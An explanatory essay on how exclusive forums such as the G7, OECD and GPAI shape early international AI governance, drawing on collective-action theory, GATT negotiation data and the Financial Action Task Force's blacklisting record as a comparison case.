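# Why exclusive forums such as the G7, OECD and Global Partnership on AI shape early international AI governance

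## What the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI are

The G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) are international bodies through which governments, mostly of rich democracies, agreed on some of the first international texts on AI. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In 2023, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

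All three are exclusive forums, which means the existing members choose who else can join, by invitation, formal accession or a test of shared values. Academic writers often call such a body a club. Universal forums, such as UNESCO and the UN General Assembly, are open to every state. China belongs to both of these universal forums but to none of the three exclusive ones.

The three have little in common legally. The G7 has no legal existence, the OECD is a treaty-based organization, and GPAI is a partnership that now depends on the OECD's staff.

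### The G7

The Group of Seven consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026), six of them first met at Rambouillet in 1975, after the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia made it a G8 from the late 1990s until 2014, when the others shut it out over Crimea. (The ministry dates Russia's entry to 1998, Malay Mail (2026) to 1997.)

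The European Union attends every G7 summit, but sources describe its status differently. The French Treasury counts it as a member in *France’s G7 Presidency in 2026*. Malay Mail does not include it among the seven and notes that it never holds the presidency. The French Foreign Ministry says the G7 has no official members and no permanent secretariat.

The G7 presidency passes to a different country each January. The presiding government hosts the leaders' summit, organises the ministers' meetings and supplies the resources. For 2026 France set up seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups. The presidency also decides which outsiders to invite. Canada hosted nine guest countries in 2025, including India and South Korea, but an invitation covers one summit and does not confer membership. The G7 has no procedure for admitting permanent members, so the seven would have to agree among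 themselves to add one. Kirton (2026) recounts a 2025 proposal by Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry to add Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain, and to create a permanent secretariat. By June 2026 the group had done neither.

The G7 has no charter and therefore no voting procedure. By custom rather than law, it decides by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no member objects. It issues its texts in the name of all the members, usually beginning with "We", and in practice each member can veto any sentence.

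The texts are soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and codes that are not legally binding. A government that ignores a G7 communiqué breaks no treaty and cannot be taken to court for it, though it may lose some standing with the other six members. The commitment has legal force inside a country only if that country legislates.

### The OECD

The OECD is a formal organisation with a treaty, a headquarters in Paris and permanent staff. Twenty countries founded it in 1960, and it now has 38 members across Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Its legal powers come from the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960).

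Every act of the organisation comes from its Council, on which all members sit. The Council can take decisions, which bind the members, or make recommendations, which do not. Both require the agreement of all members, so the consensus rule applies here too, this time set by treaty. A government that dislikes a draft can block it or abstain, in which case the text applies only to the other members. Even a decision does not bind a member until that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

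The OECD's work on AI is non-binding. The 2019 principles form part of a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. States can adhere to a Recommendation without belonging to the OECD.

Joining the organisation is much harder. The Council must agree unanimously to invite a new member, and on this decision a government may abstain only if the whole Council agrees. The OECD's committees first examine the candidate one policy area at a time. Croatia has been going through this process since January 2022. Xinhua's *Croatia says OECD bid remains on track despite procedural delay* (2026) reported that by December 2026 it had finished with 21 of 25 committees. It was then held up in the Trade Committee. According to Večernji list's *Kako je i Hrvatska postala žrtva trgovinskog rata?*, Bulgaria's ambassador to the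 EU said on 30 November that the committee was still waiting for American consent to the bids of all three EU candidates, Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania. Croatia's economy minister played down talk of a blockade and attributed the delay to trade friction between the EU and the United States. If that is right, a dispute unrelated to a candidate's own record can delay its entry.

The main difference between the OECD and the G7 is that the OECD has a permanent staff. Under the OECD Convention, the Council appoints a Secretary-General for a five-year term. The Secretary-General may put proposals to any OECD body, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. Members share the organisation's costs on an agreed scale.

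### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began in June 2020 with fourteen countries and the EU as founding members. It was meant to bring governments together with specialists from universities, companies and civil society, and to turn general principles into practical projects. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) based GPAI on the "shared democratic values" set out in the OECD Recommendation. In July 2024 GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in a partnership that then had 44 countries by the OECD's count (OECD, 2024).

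GPAI now has 46 member countries, plus the EU. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out three conditions for joining. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, show that it has actively promoted responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate competent experts. It must also commit to paying dues of €20,000 a year. Existing members then decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep an applicant out.

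GPAI's Council of ministers and senior outside figures gives general direction. Most of the work goes through a Plenary that meets twice a year, approves the work programme, endorses policy papers and decides on new members. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups can attend the Plenary and speak, but do not take part in its decisions. Between meetings, a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals. More than 500 experts contribute through working groups, with centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, and the OECD Secretariat provides support. GPAI produces declarations, studies and tools that members may use or ignore, and it has no equivalent of the OECD's binding decisions.

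### How the three fit together

In principle, the three bodies divide the work between them. G7 leaders and ministers give political direction, but the chair changes every year and the group has no permanent office to carry out the work. The OECD has the staff and committees to draft a text and maintain it for years. GPAI was supposed to add the expert work. For example, to follow up on the G7's code of conduct, the OECD runs the scheme through which AI developers report how they manage risk, and publishes analyses of their reports, such as *Inside AI risk management*.

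Every G7 country is in the OECD. GPAI includes all 38 OECD countries, as listed in the OECD's *How to apply effective governance to harness the benefits of A.I*, and eight others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

| | G7 | OECD | GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven G7 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Attends every summit | Takes part, but is not one of the 38 | Takes part alongside the 46 countries |
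| South Korea | No (guest in 2025) | Yes | Yes, as a founder |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No (guest in 2019 and 2025) | No | Yes, as a founder |
| China | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No |

The Netherlands and Taiwan are of interest because the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

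### How AI reached the agenda: Takamatsu, 2016

AI came to the G7 through a meeting of its ministers for information and communication technology on 29 and 30 April 2016. Japan, which held the presidency, hosted the meeting in Takamatsu. It was the ministers' first such meeting in 21 years. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, attended as observers.

Two weeks before the meeting, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi (prime minister since 2025), would present eight principles for AI research and call for deeper discussions involving the OECD. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol a month before the report. The one-page handout for the meeting, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists the principles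 as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability, each with a one-line explanation. Controllability, for instance, means that humans can control the AI system. The proposal is modelled on the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security.

Accounts differ a little on what the other ministers agreed to. Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a UN forum, described the proposal as one for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" international framework, with the G7 leading the discussion, and wrote that the participating countries agreed to it. On the day, The Japan Times (2016) reported only that Takaichi said she had general support for further discussion. The joint declaration that the ministers adopted (G7, 2016) mentions AI in just one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics, and does not include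 the eight principles. The ministers therefore seem to have agreed to discuss principles without adopting any.

The closing statements in *Joint Press Conference* (2016), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, are more supportive of the idea. Takaichi said that the G7 should lead in developing AI principles, working with the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and others. The British minister, Ed Vaizey, called Japan's approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles. Andrus Ansip of the European Commission, talking about data flows, described the G7 countries as "like-minded", a diplomatic term for states with similar political systems and policy aims, which here means market democracies.

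A year later Japan had a fuller draft ready for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explicitly presented the draft as soft law, arguing that AI was still developing and regulation would be inappropriate.

Discussion of AI continued under Italy's G7 presidency in 2017, and in 2018 Canada, as chair, obtained both a statement on AI from the innovation ministers and a "common vision" from the leaders at their Charlevoix summit (Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Canada and France, the 2019 chair, then led the effort to set up GPAI. Japan held the presidency again in 2023, the year of the code of conduct.

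### Where they stand among other bodies

By then many other institutions had taken up AI. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that work on one issue with no hierarchy among them.

Natorski sorts the main AI frameworks, as of mid-2025, by whether they grew out of an existing body or are new, and by whether their membership is open or closed. The closed frameworks from existing bodies include the EU's AI Act, the African Union's strategy, NATO's strategy and the guidelines of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The AI Partnership for Defence is closed and new. The open frameworks from existing bodies include the G7's Hiroshima process (which produced the code of conduct), the OECD Recommendation, UNESCO's recommendation and the resolutions of the UN General Assembly. Natorski classes GPAI as open and new, along with the AI summits that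 began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Natorski groups the G7 with the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, but also describes the G7 and the OECD as "restricted" frameworks. The two descriptions are compatible because the G7 and the OECD restrict membership but leave their texts fairly open to other governments. The OECD Recommendation had 47 adherents in 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation, and the Hiroshima process has a Friends Group of 54 states and the EU, including Kenya, Laos and Vietnam. Outside governments can sign up to what the members wrote, but this does not give them a seat or a veto when the members write the next text. Any country can apply to join GPAI, but all its members must accept the application.

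In November 2026, China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement for a new AI organisation that it proposed and will host, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

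## The argument for starting with a small group of similar states

Supporters of small forums claim that small groups agree faster than large ones, and that similar states agree faster than dissimilar ones. Both claims come from research on international cooperation that predates AI policy. They are easy to confuse, but they do not always support the same choice of members.

### Why numbers matter

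Most versions of the argument start from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson wrote about collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to provide them. The central point, as Keohane (1982) summarised it in *The demand for international regimes*, is that an actor that is large relative to the group has more reason both to provide a collective good and to organise others to provide it.

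Suppose that a shared rule is worth 100 units, spread evenly over the group, and that drafting and negotiating it costs one government 10. Among 7 states each gains about 14, so any one of them would do the work alone. Among 38 each gains 2.6, and among 193 about half a unit, so each waits for somebody else. (Real states differ in size, and a very big member of a large body may still find the work worthwhile.)

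Bargaining is also harder in a larger group. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, assumes that every negotiation takes resources, and that more actors make it slower and more cumbersome.

After 1945, governments nevertheless built many of their institutions to be large. According to *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992), the United States defined the postwar system by its opposition to bilateral and discriminatory deals, which it believed gave the powerful more leverage over the weak. The system was also meant to be universal, with fairly low barriers to entry. The suspicion that small groups favour the strong therefore dates back at least to the founding of these large institutions.

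In 2009 Moisés Naím, then editor of the magazine Foreign Policy, argued in his essay "Minilateralism" that negotiating among all countries had stopped working. He pointed to stalled global talks on trade and climate, and proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem. Membership would depend on a country's effect on the problem rather than its similarity to other members, so a group on AI would very probably include China. Supporters of the G7 or the OECD therefore need to argue that members should be similar, in addition to claiming that a few rich democracies host most frontier AI development.

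### A worked example

If each member of a forum that decides by consensus independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given draft, the chance that all n members accept it is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 70% for 7 states, 14% for 38 and 0.005% for 193. The number of pairs of states whose views somebody must reconcile, n(n − 1)/2, also grows much faster than the membership.

Governments do not decide independently, though. Those with similar laws, industries and allies tend to like and dislike the same drafts. Suppose nine drafts in ten fit the members' common outlook, and each member accepts such a draft with probability 0.99. The tenth does not fit, and each member accepts it with probability 0.59. Each member still accepts 95% of all drafts on average, but the refusals are now concentrated on the same few drafts.

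| | 7 states | 38 states | 193 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states | 21 | 703 | 18,528 |
| Chance of unanimity if members decide independently | 70% | 14% | 0.005% |
| Chance if they partly share an outlook | 84% | 61% | 13% |
| Chance if they always decide alike | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A group of 38 states with a partly shared outlook does nearly as well as 7 states that decide independently. If the members always decide alike, the size of the group makes no difference.

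One dissimilar member can also lower the chance of agreement more than many similar ones. If the 7 independent states are joined by an eighth that is as likely to object as to accept, the chance of unanimity falls from 70% to 35%. Adding 13 more states that each accept 95% of the time would lower it about as much, to 36%. On these numbers, a forum that wants quick agreement should worry less about its size than about admitting a government that often disagrees with the rest.

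The probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that governments can only accept or reject each draft. Real negotiators revise a draft until the objections stop, so a large membership will often lead to delay and weaker wording, and less often to outright failure. The count of pairs also overstates the difficulty, because a chair or secretariat can collect comments from 193 governments without arranging 18,528 conversations. Koremenos and colleagues expect larger groups to centralise their bargaining for this reason.

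### When a club makes sense

Koremenos and colleagues also offer conjectures about when states will restrict membership. They use the word "conjectures" because they reason from a common theory without formally deriving each result. They leave the testing to case studies.

States should restrict membership when an agreement is hard to enforce, in the sense that each member could gain by cheating, because cheating becomes a worse problem as membership grows. If the benefits go only to members, outsiders also have a reason to meet the conditions for joining.

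Uncertainty about what other governments want should have the same effect. A demanding entry test then works as a signal, because a government that intends to break the rules will not want to make large sacrifices to join. NATO, for example, requires applicants to meet political conditions and bring their armed forces up to an agreed level. GPAI's requirement that applicants have promoted responsible AI is a similar signal, though its dues reveal little because states can easily afford them.

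Disputes over who gets what should instead favour a wider membership, because more members make more trades possible, and a government that does badly against one partner can do well against another. Technical standards also favour openness, since everyone gains from wider use and nobody gains by cheating. Koremenos and colleagues add that states left outside might evade or undermine the rules.

AI policy includes all of these problems, so the theory does not recommend one membership for the whole subject. A limit on what developers may train favours a small group, because each state would have a reason to cheat if doing so helped its own companies gain ground. A common definition of an AI incident gives states little reason to cheat, so the group that agrees on it can be open to all. Access to chips and models is largely a question of distribution, and on this theory a club of countries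 that already have them is a poor place to settle it.

### Why the G7 in particular

In *How Informality Can Address Emerging Issues*, Morin, Dobson and colleagues (2019) make the fullest argument for using the G7 on AI. The paper grew out of a May 2018 meeting in Quebec City of 35 scholars, who sent their findings to the G7 leaders' representatives before the Charlevoix summit. Morin and colleagues were advising the G7 on how to make the most of the forum, which matters when weighing their argument.

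International institutions can be sorted by how formal they are and how alike their members are. The UN is formal and diverse. The OECD is formal and like-minded. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, is informal and diverse, and the G7 is informal and like-minded.

A formal body's mandate helps it deal with familiar problems but hinders it with new ones. Morin and colleagues think AI is a new problem because it cuts across the subjects that existing bodies divide among themselves and raises questions for which governments have no precedent. An informal group can simply put such a subject on its agenda. If its members are also like-minded, they should reach consensus sooner than a diverse group would. They can then try out a solution, hand the work to a formal body or set up a new one. Diverse bodies act as "second-movers", building on what the smaller group started.

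Morin and colleagues limit this claim, accepting that a small group may be unable to solve a global problem alone and has less legitimacy than a larger one. They also say the G7 keeps returning to trade liberalisation and climate change, which it is poorly designed to handle.

Morin and colleagues cite the G7's own history as evidence. They credit the group with managing Eastern Europe's transition after the Cold War, helping to create the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and settling the terms that ended the Kosovo war in 1999. However, the Kosovo case supports only part of the argument. The foreign ministers who negotiated those terms included Russia's, and Morin and colleagues call Russia's role crucial. They also say that the group had ignored its own criteria of shared values when it admitted Russia. Over Kosovo, it helped to have a small, informal group that included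 the state whose consent mattered, which is closer to Naím's argument than to the case for similarity.

Agreement among similar states also doesn't have to mean agreement on rules. Morin and colleagues thought the G7 should be able to achieve limits on AI weapons, because experts agreed about the dangers. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) observe in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Rich states with advanced armed forces may well agree that they don't want a ban.

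### The evidence from trade talks

Cihon and colleagues are open to central institutions for AI but see their slowness as a drawback. They expect talks on a new technology to go slowly when a few states have much larger stakes in it than the rest, or when states and companies differ greatly in what they know. Both conditions hold for AI. While the talks continue, the technology's developers can set the rules in practice.

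Their main figures on speed come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade system that became the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to negotiate a 38% cut. The later talks took more than eleven times as long and produced a cut about one and a half times as large.

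The comparison looks much weaker next to the rounds in between. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*, a column by the economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose, reprints the full set of figures:

| Round | Start | Members | Months | Average tariff cut | Cut per year of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva I | 1947 | 19 | 8 | 26% | 39.0 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 20 | 8 | 3% | 4.5 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 33 | 8 | 4% | 6.0 |
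| Geneva II | 1955 | 35 | 16 | 3% | 2.3 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 40 | 10 | 4% | 4.8 |
| Kennedy | 1963 | 74 | 42 | 37% | 10.6 |
| Tokyo | 1974 | 84 | 74 | 33% | 5.4 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 125 | 91 | 38% | 5.0 |

Later GATT rounds took longer, but the Uruguay Round cut tariffs about as fast, per year of talks, as the small rounds of 1949 to 1960. The Kennedy Round, with 74 members, cut them about twice as fast as most of those small rounds. The first round is the only one in which a small group made large cuts quickly. In 1949, a group of almost the same size negotiated for the same eight months and cut tariffs by 3%.

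The figures also differ in coverage. Those for the first five rounds, including 1947, measure cuts by the United States alone, while the later ones cover industrial countries generally. Sources also count the participants differently. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012), the longer paper behind the column, gives 23 participants and six months for the 1947 round.

Other things changed along with the membership. VoxEU's *Reviving WTO* lists several:

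- The early rounds had dealt with the easy tariffs, which left the ones that governments most wanted to keep.
- The agenda had grown to take in services and intellectual property, where even rich countries struggled to measure the barriers.
- The end of the Cold War may have weakened the political will for a deal.

According to the same column, the active lead negotiators until 2003 were always the United States, the main European countries and a few other developed states. A small group therefore led the slow rounds as well as the fast ones, including the Uruguay Round with its 125 parties.

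The figures originally come from *Why is it so difficult?* (2007), an article by the economist Will Martin with Patrick Messerlin. They did not blame the WTO's troubles on its growing membership, which they thought the system had handled reasonably well. In their view, it mattered more that few industrial tariffs were left to bargain over.

Better evidence comes from smaller trade deals, of which there are many more. Moser and Rose studied 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months to negotiate on average. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of partners makes unfinished talks about 36% less likely to conclude at any given moment, with the other factors in their statistical model held constant. By the same measure, talks between partners from different regions were about half as likely to conclude as talks within one region.

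These results support the claims for both small size and similarity, but they only partly fit the G7. Income gaps between partners had no measurable effect on how long the talks took. The similarity that mattered was being in the same region, and the G7 spans North America, Europe and Japan. Richer partners did finish sooner, which favours the G7. The sample contains only agreements that governments eventually signed, so it cannot show how often large or mixed groups gave up. The agenda also matters, since trade deals with more provisions take significantly longer to negotiate and ratify, according to *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*.

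The trade record makes it likely that extra parties slow a negotiation, but it does not show that moving a subject from 193 states to 7 would speed up negotiations by nearly as much as the 1947 comparison suggests.

### Breadth and depth

Supporters of small groups expect them to reach agreement faster and on more demanding terms. Political scientists describe a trade-off between an agreement's breadth, meaning how many states take part, and its depth, meaning how much it requires of them.

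When decisions require consensus, adding a member can lower the strictest rule the group could agree on or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose the strictest rules that four states would accept are 9, 8, 5 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. All four can agree on nothing stricter than 3, while the two most ambitious can agree on a rule as strict as 8.

Cihon and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change as a case where every party got a weaker agreement so that one country could take part. The negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with strong legal duties, so they settled for a system of pledges and reviews with few such duties, which a president could join without the Senate. The United States then left anyway. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central AI institution will probably have to choose between restricting its membership "to have teeth"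 and accepting weaker powers to gain wide participation.

Exclusive forums have not always used this advantage. The G7 and the OECD may have gained speed or detail from their small membership, but their texts on AI are still soft law.

#### Starting with the ambitious

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) proposed a way to soften the trade-off. They noted that multilateral organisations rarely start at full size. States can build one in sequence, starting with the most willing members and admitting more reluctant ones later. They expected this to produce more cooperation than if the same states had founded the organisation together. They checked the idea against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

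The four states above provide a simplified example. The two ambitious ones found the group and set its standard at 8. The state with a limit of 5 then applies. It would never have agreed to write a standard of 8, but it must now accept that standard or stay out, and it joins if membership brings enough other benefits. It gains a veto, but the founders have one too. At the founding, the consensus rule would have let the least ambitious state keep the standard low, but now it lets the founders block any attempt to lower the standard to 5.

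Starting with a small group of similar states works only if membership is worth having. A government that loses nothing by staying outside has no reason to accept a stricter rule than it would prefer. Later members must also accept the existing rule as it stands, because the advantage of starting small disappears if the founders renegotiate the rule for each applicant.

The founders also need to be the ambitious states, and similar states are not necessarily ambitious. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the most ambitious proposal then under discussion. Cihon and colleagues recount that the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, even though the group had only seven member governments, all like-minded.

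#### Different duties for different members

In a 2004 article in the journal International Organization, the political scientist Michael Gilligan argued that the trade-off assumes every member must adopt the same policy. If an agreement lets its members take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join at a low level without lowering the others' obligations. The four states in the example could then sign one agreement at 9, 8, 5 and 3.

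For AI, letting states take on different duties would considerably weaken the case for a closed group. All countries could take part from the start, with those that host frontier developers accepting duties to inspect them and others signing up to general principles. However, a state may accept strict duties only because its rivals do the same, and letting a rival join with weaker ones could make that state withdraw its offer. Varied duties work best where states want to act regardless of what others do.

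*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, raises the possibility that the trade-off can also appear later, with an institution becoming less effective as it admits members even if it had no such problem at its founding. The WTO works by consensus, so each new member is one more state that could object to the next agreement, even if it accepted all the earlier ones. Admitting states in sequence can protect existing rules but does not make new ones easier to write, which is a drawback for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

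### Why the first text matters later

All of this matters more because later negotiators usually do not start afresh. Early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. This effect, called path dependence, affects both what the rules contain and who gets to write them.

Climate policy shows how early agreements can shape the content of later ones. Cihon and colleagues trace the use of targets and timetables from a treaty on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, then to the Kyoto Protocol and the pledges that most countries make under the Paris Agreement. Negotiators kept reusing an approach that an earlier group had chosen for a different problem.

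Koremenos and colleagues observe that a choice about membership at one stage becomes a fixed condition at the next, because the institution then determines who has standing in later talks. They cite the UN Security Council, whose founders left out Japan and Germany in 1944–45. Neither country has been able to reverse that decision, despite its later economic weight.

The first text on AI governance may shape everything that follows, which gives supporters of small forums a reason to produce a good one early and governments outside them a reason to object early.

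States can also engage in forum shopping, which means moving an issue to the body most likely to give them the outcome they want. They may switch between existing bodies, leave one, create a new one, or work in several and play them off against each other. After the American veto in 2019, talks on the Franco-Canadian panel moved from the G7 to the OECD.

Intellectual property is the standard case, and scholars describe it differently. Koremenos and colleagues say that the countries with the most patents moved the issue from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO because the WTO had better means of enforcement. Cihon and colleagues describe a long contest in which developed states first kept the issue away from the UN's trade and development body and then took it to the WTO over the protests of developing states. Both accounts can be true, because the WTO's enforcement was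 better for the countries that had patents to enforce.

The same doubt applies to AI. A group of rich democracies may write the first text because small, similar groups are efficient, or because its members prefer a forum where China and most developing countries have no vote. Either explanation would predict an early, quick agreement. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that research on other subjects has found both path dependence and this kind of forum shopping wherever institutions overlap. They leave the question of whether AI follows the pattern to future work.

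Weaker actors can also engage in forum shopping, although Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful cases. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and got a treaty elsewhere. Companies also choose between forums. Leading AI firms sat on the OECD's expert group on AI and seemed to give less priority to UN meetings.

A club that works well at first may make a wider agreement harder to reach later. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) make this point about a possible international body for AI standards in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The team included Duncan Snidal, a co-author of *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They accept that smaller groups, either the states at the frontier of AI or aligned states with relevant expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first.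 But they warn that governance clubs, while they make decisions easier, "may make it harder to enlist other countries later in the process".

Ho and colleagues do not explain why. One plausible reason is that states joining late have to accept wording they did not help write, and in AI they may also see the club as an alliance against them. This directly challenges sequential admission, which depends on the reluctant states eventually wanting to join. However, Ho and colleagues do not think that recruitment must fail. Their example of success is the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering were adopted by many states that were not full members but saw the standards as in their own interests.

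## Two earlier cases: the Financial Action Task Force and the OECD investment treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, is the usual example of a small group whose rules spread almost everywhere. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty that OECD members began negotiating in 1995, is a well-known failure. Rich market democracies dominated both the FATF and the OECD, so the kind of members involved cannot explain why one effort succeeded and the other failed.

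### Sixteen members and forty recommendations

Money laundering means disguising where illegal money came from so that criminals can use it openly. In the 1980s governments worried mostly about drug money. The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit, in the economic declaration of 16 July 1989. OXIO's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* describes the paragraph that created it as very short. The leaders intended the FATF to be temporary. Its members renewed the mandate for a few years at a time until 2019, when they made it open-ended.

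The FATF's founders were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. Switzerland and Luxembourg were among the eight, so the group included important banking centres from the start.

By April 1990, nine months after the summit, the sixteen had agreed on Forty Recommendations. Under the core ones, governments should make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The group worked fast, but it built on a UN convention of December 1988 that already required its parties to criminalise the laundering of drug money. The FATF's main addition was a set of detailed duties for banks.

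The FATF then extended its work to the proceeds of all serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *FATF* by CTIF-CFI, the Belgian financial intelligence unit. It later added the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

### How the rules reached 200 jurisdictions

Like the G7's texts on AI, the FATF's recommendations are not legally binding. They spread because the FATF combined them with inspections, regional branches and public lists.

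Roughly every ten years, a team of experts examines each country using a manual of nearly 200 pages. The team checks the country's laws and then visits to see whether the authorities apply them. The members discuss the team's report before publishing it.

Countries outside the FATF take part through nine regional bodies, covering regions such as the Caribbean, West Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Governments in these bodies commit to the FATF's standards and review one another, but most are not FATF members. The Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force* adds that countries with inadequate rules come under political pressure.

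The FATF grew from 16 members to 28 by 1992. It now has 40, according to *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* by Mongolia's Financial Intelligence Unit. Two of the 40 are regional organisations. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards, so about four-fifths of them have no seat of their own in the body that writes them. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010, after the members had revised the recommendations twice. The FATF is therefore a case of sequential admission, though it no longer consists only of like-minded states.

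The members at first rejected blacklists and relied on peer pressure. They published their first list in 2000, eleven years after the founding, and have changed the system several times since. Today a country with serious gaps goes on the "grey list" if its government has promised to fix them. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, from Anguilla's Financial Intelligence Unit, explains that the FATF calls on all governments to apply extra checks to countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, counter-measures.

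The FATF cannot fine anyone, so in theory the pressure on listed countries comes from banks. National laws require banks to look more closely at business with those countries, which makes that business slower and more expensive, and some banks may give it up. The listed government then has a reason to pass the missing laws.

The political scientist Julia Morse studied this mechanism in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). According to its appendix, the FATF had listed 57 countries by June 2016 and had removed 46 of them. Of those 46, 45 came off after significant policy changes, and the other was São Tomé and Príncipe, which the FATF decided posed too little risk to need monitoring. Three FATF members, Argentina, Greece and Turkey, were on the list at some point, but no G7 country was.

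### Did the lists change laws?

Morse looked in particular at whether countries passed a law making it a crime to finance terrorism. She followed countries from 2010 and compared how likely listed and unlisted countries were to pass the law at any given moment, holding constant factors such as earlier legislation and alliances with the United States. Across the estimates in her appendix, which cover 87 to 137 countries, listed countries were about six to ten times as likely to pass it. The effect was generally stronger in countries more closely tied to international markets.

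A difference this large is good evidence that listing got governments to legislate, even though the FATF did not pick countries at random and a government must fix the gaps it has named to leave the list.

It is much less clear that banks caused the change. Morse found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank lending. In an appendix, Morse checked this by applying the same test to 2006–2008, as though the later listings had already happened, and found no such fall.

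Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this result. They found that missing economic data had left only 10 of 47 listed countries in Morse's lending estimate. When they dropped the other economic variables to include the remaining countries, the number of quarterly observations rose from 656 to 2,680, and the estimated fall in lending shrank to less than 3%, small enough to be due to chance. They also found no clear effect on bank lending, foreign investment or World Bank aid when they used a newer statistical method, better suited to countries listed at different times.

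However, the newer method has a wide margin of error for quarterly bank lending, from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so it cannot rule out Morse's 14%. Case-Ruchala and Nance's interviews with bank compliance specialists are perhaps more persuasive. A bank may screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists and can buy detailed data on each client, so it learns little from a list of countries.

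Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared blacklisted countries with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the listing. Nershi found that the listing had contributed to a significant fall in GDP per person in some blacklisted countries. Financial institutions, by contrast, did not lose money after news that they were involved in a laundering investigation. Nershi concludes that politics did more than economics to spread anti-money-laundering laws.

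The political scientist J. C. Sharman had reached a similar view in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008). He argued that developing countries adopted the rules through coercion, imitation and competition, despite little evidence that the rules worked. One official told him that the prospect of blacklisting was like "a gun to the head". Governments may well have acted on this fear even if banks seldom carried out the threat.

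### Did the laws reduce money laundering?

Nearly every country now has a framework based on the Forty Recommendations, according to *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018). But a country can pass every required law and still have as much laundering as before.

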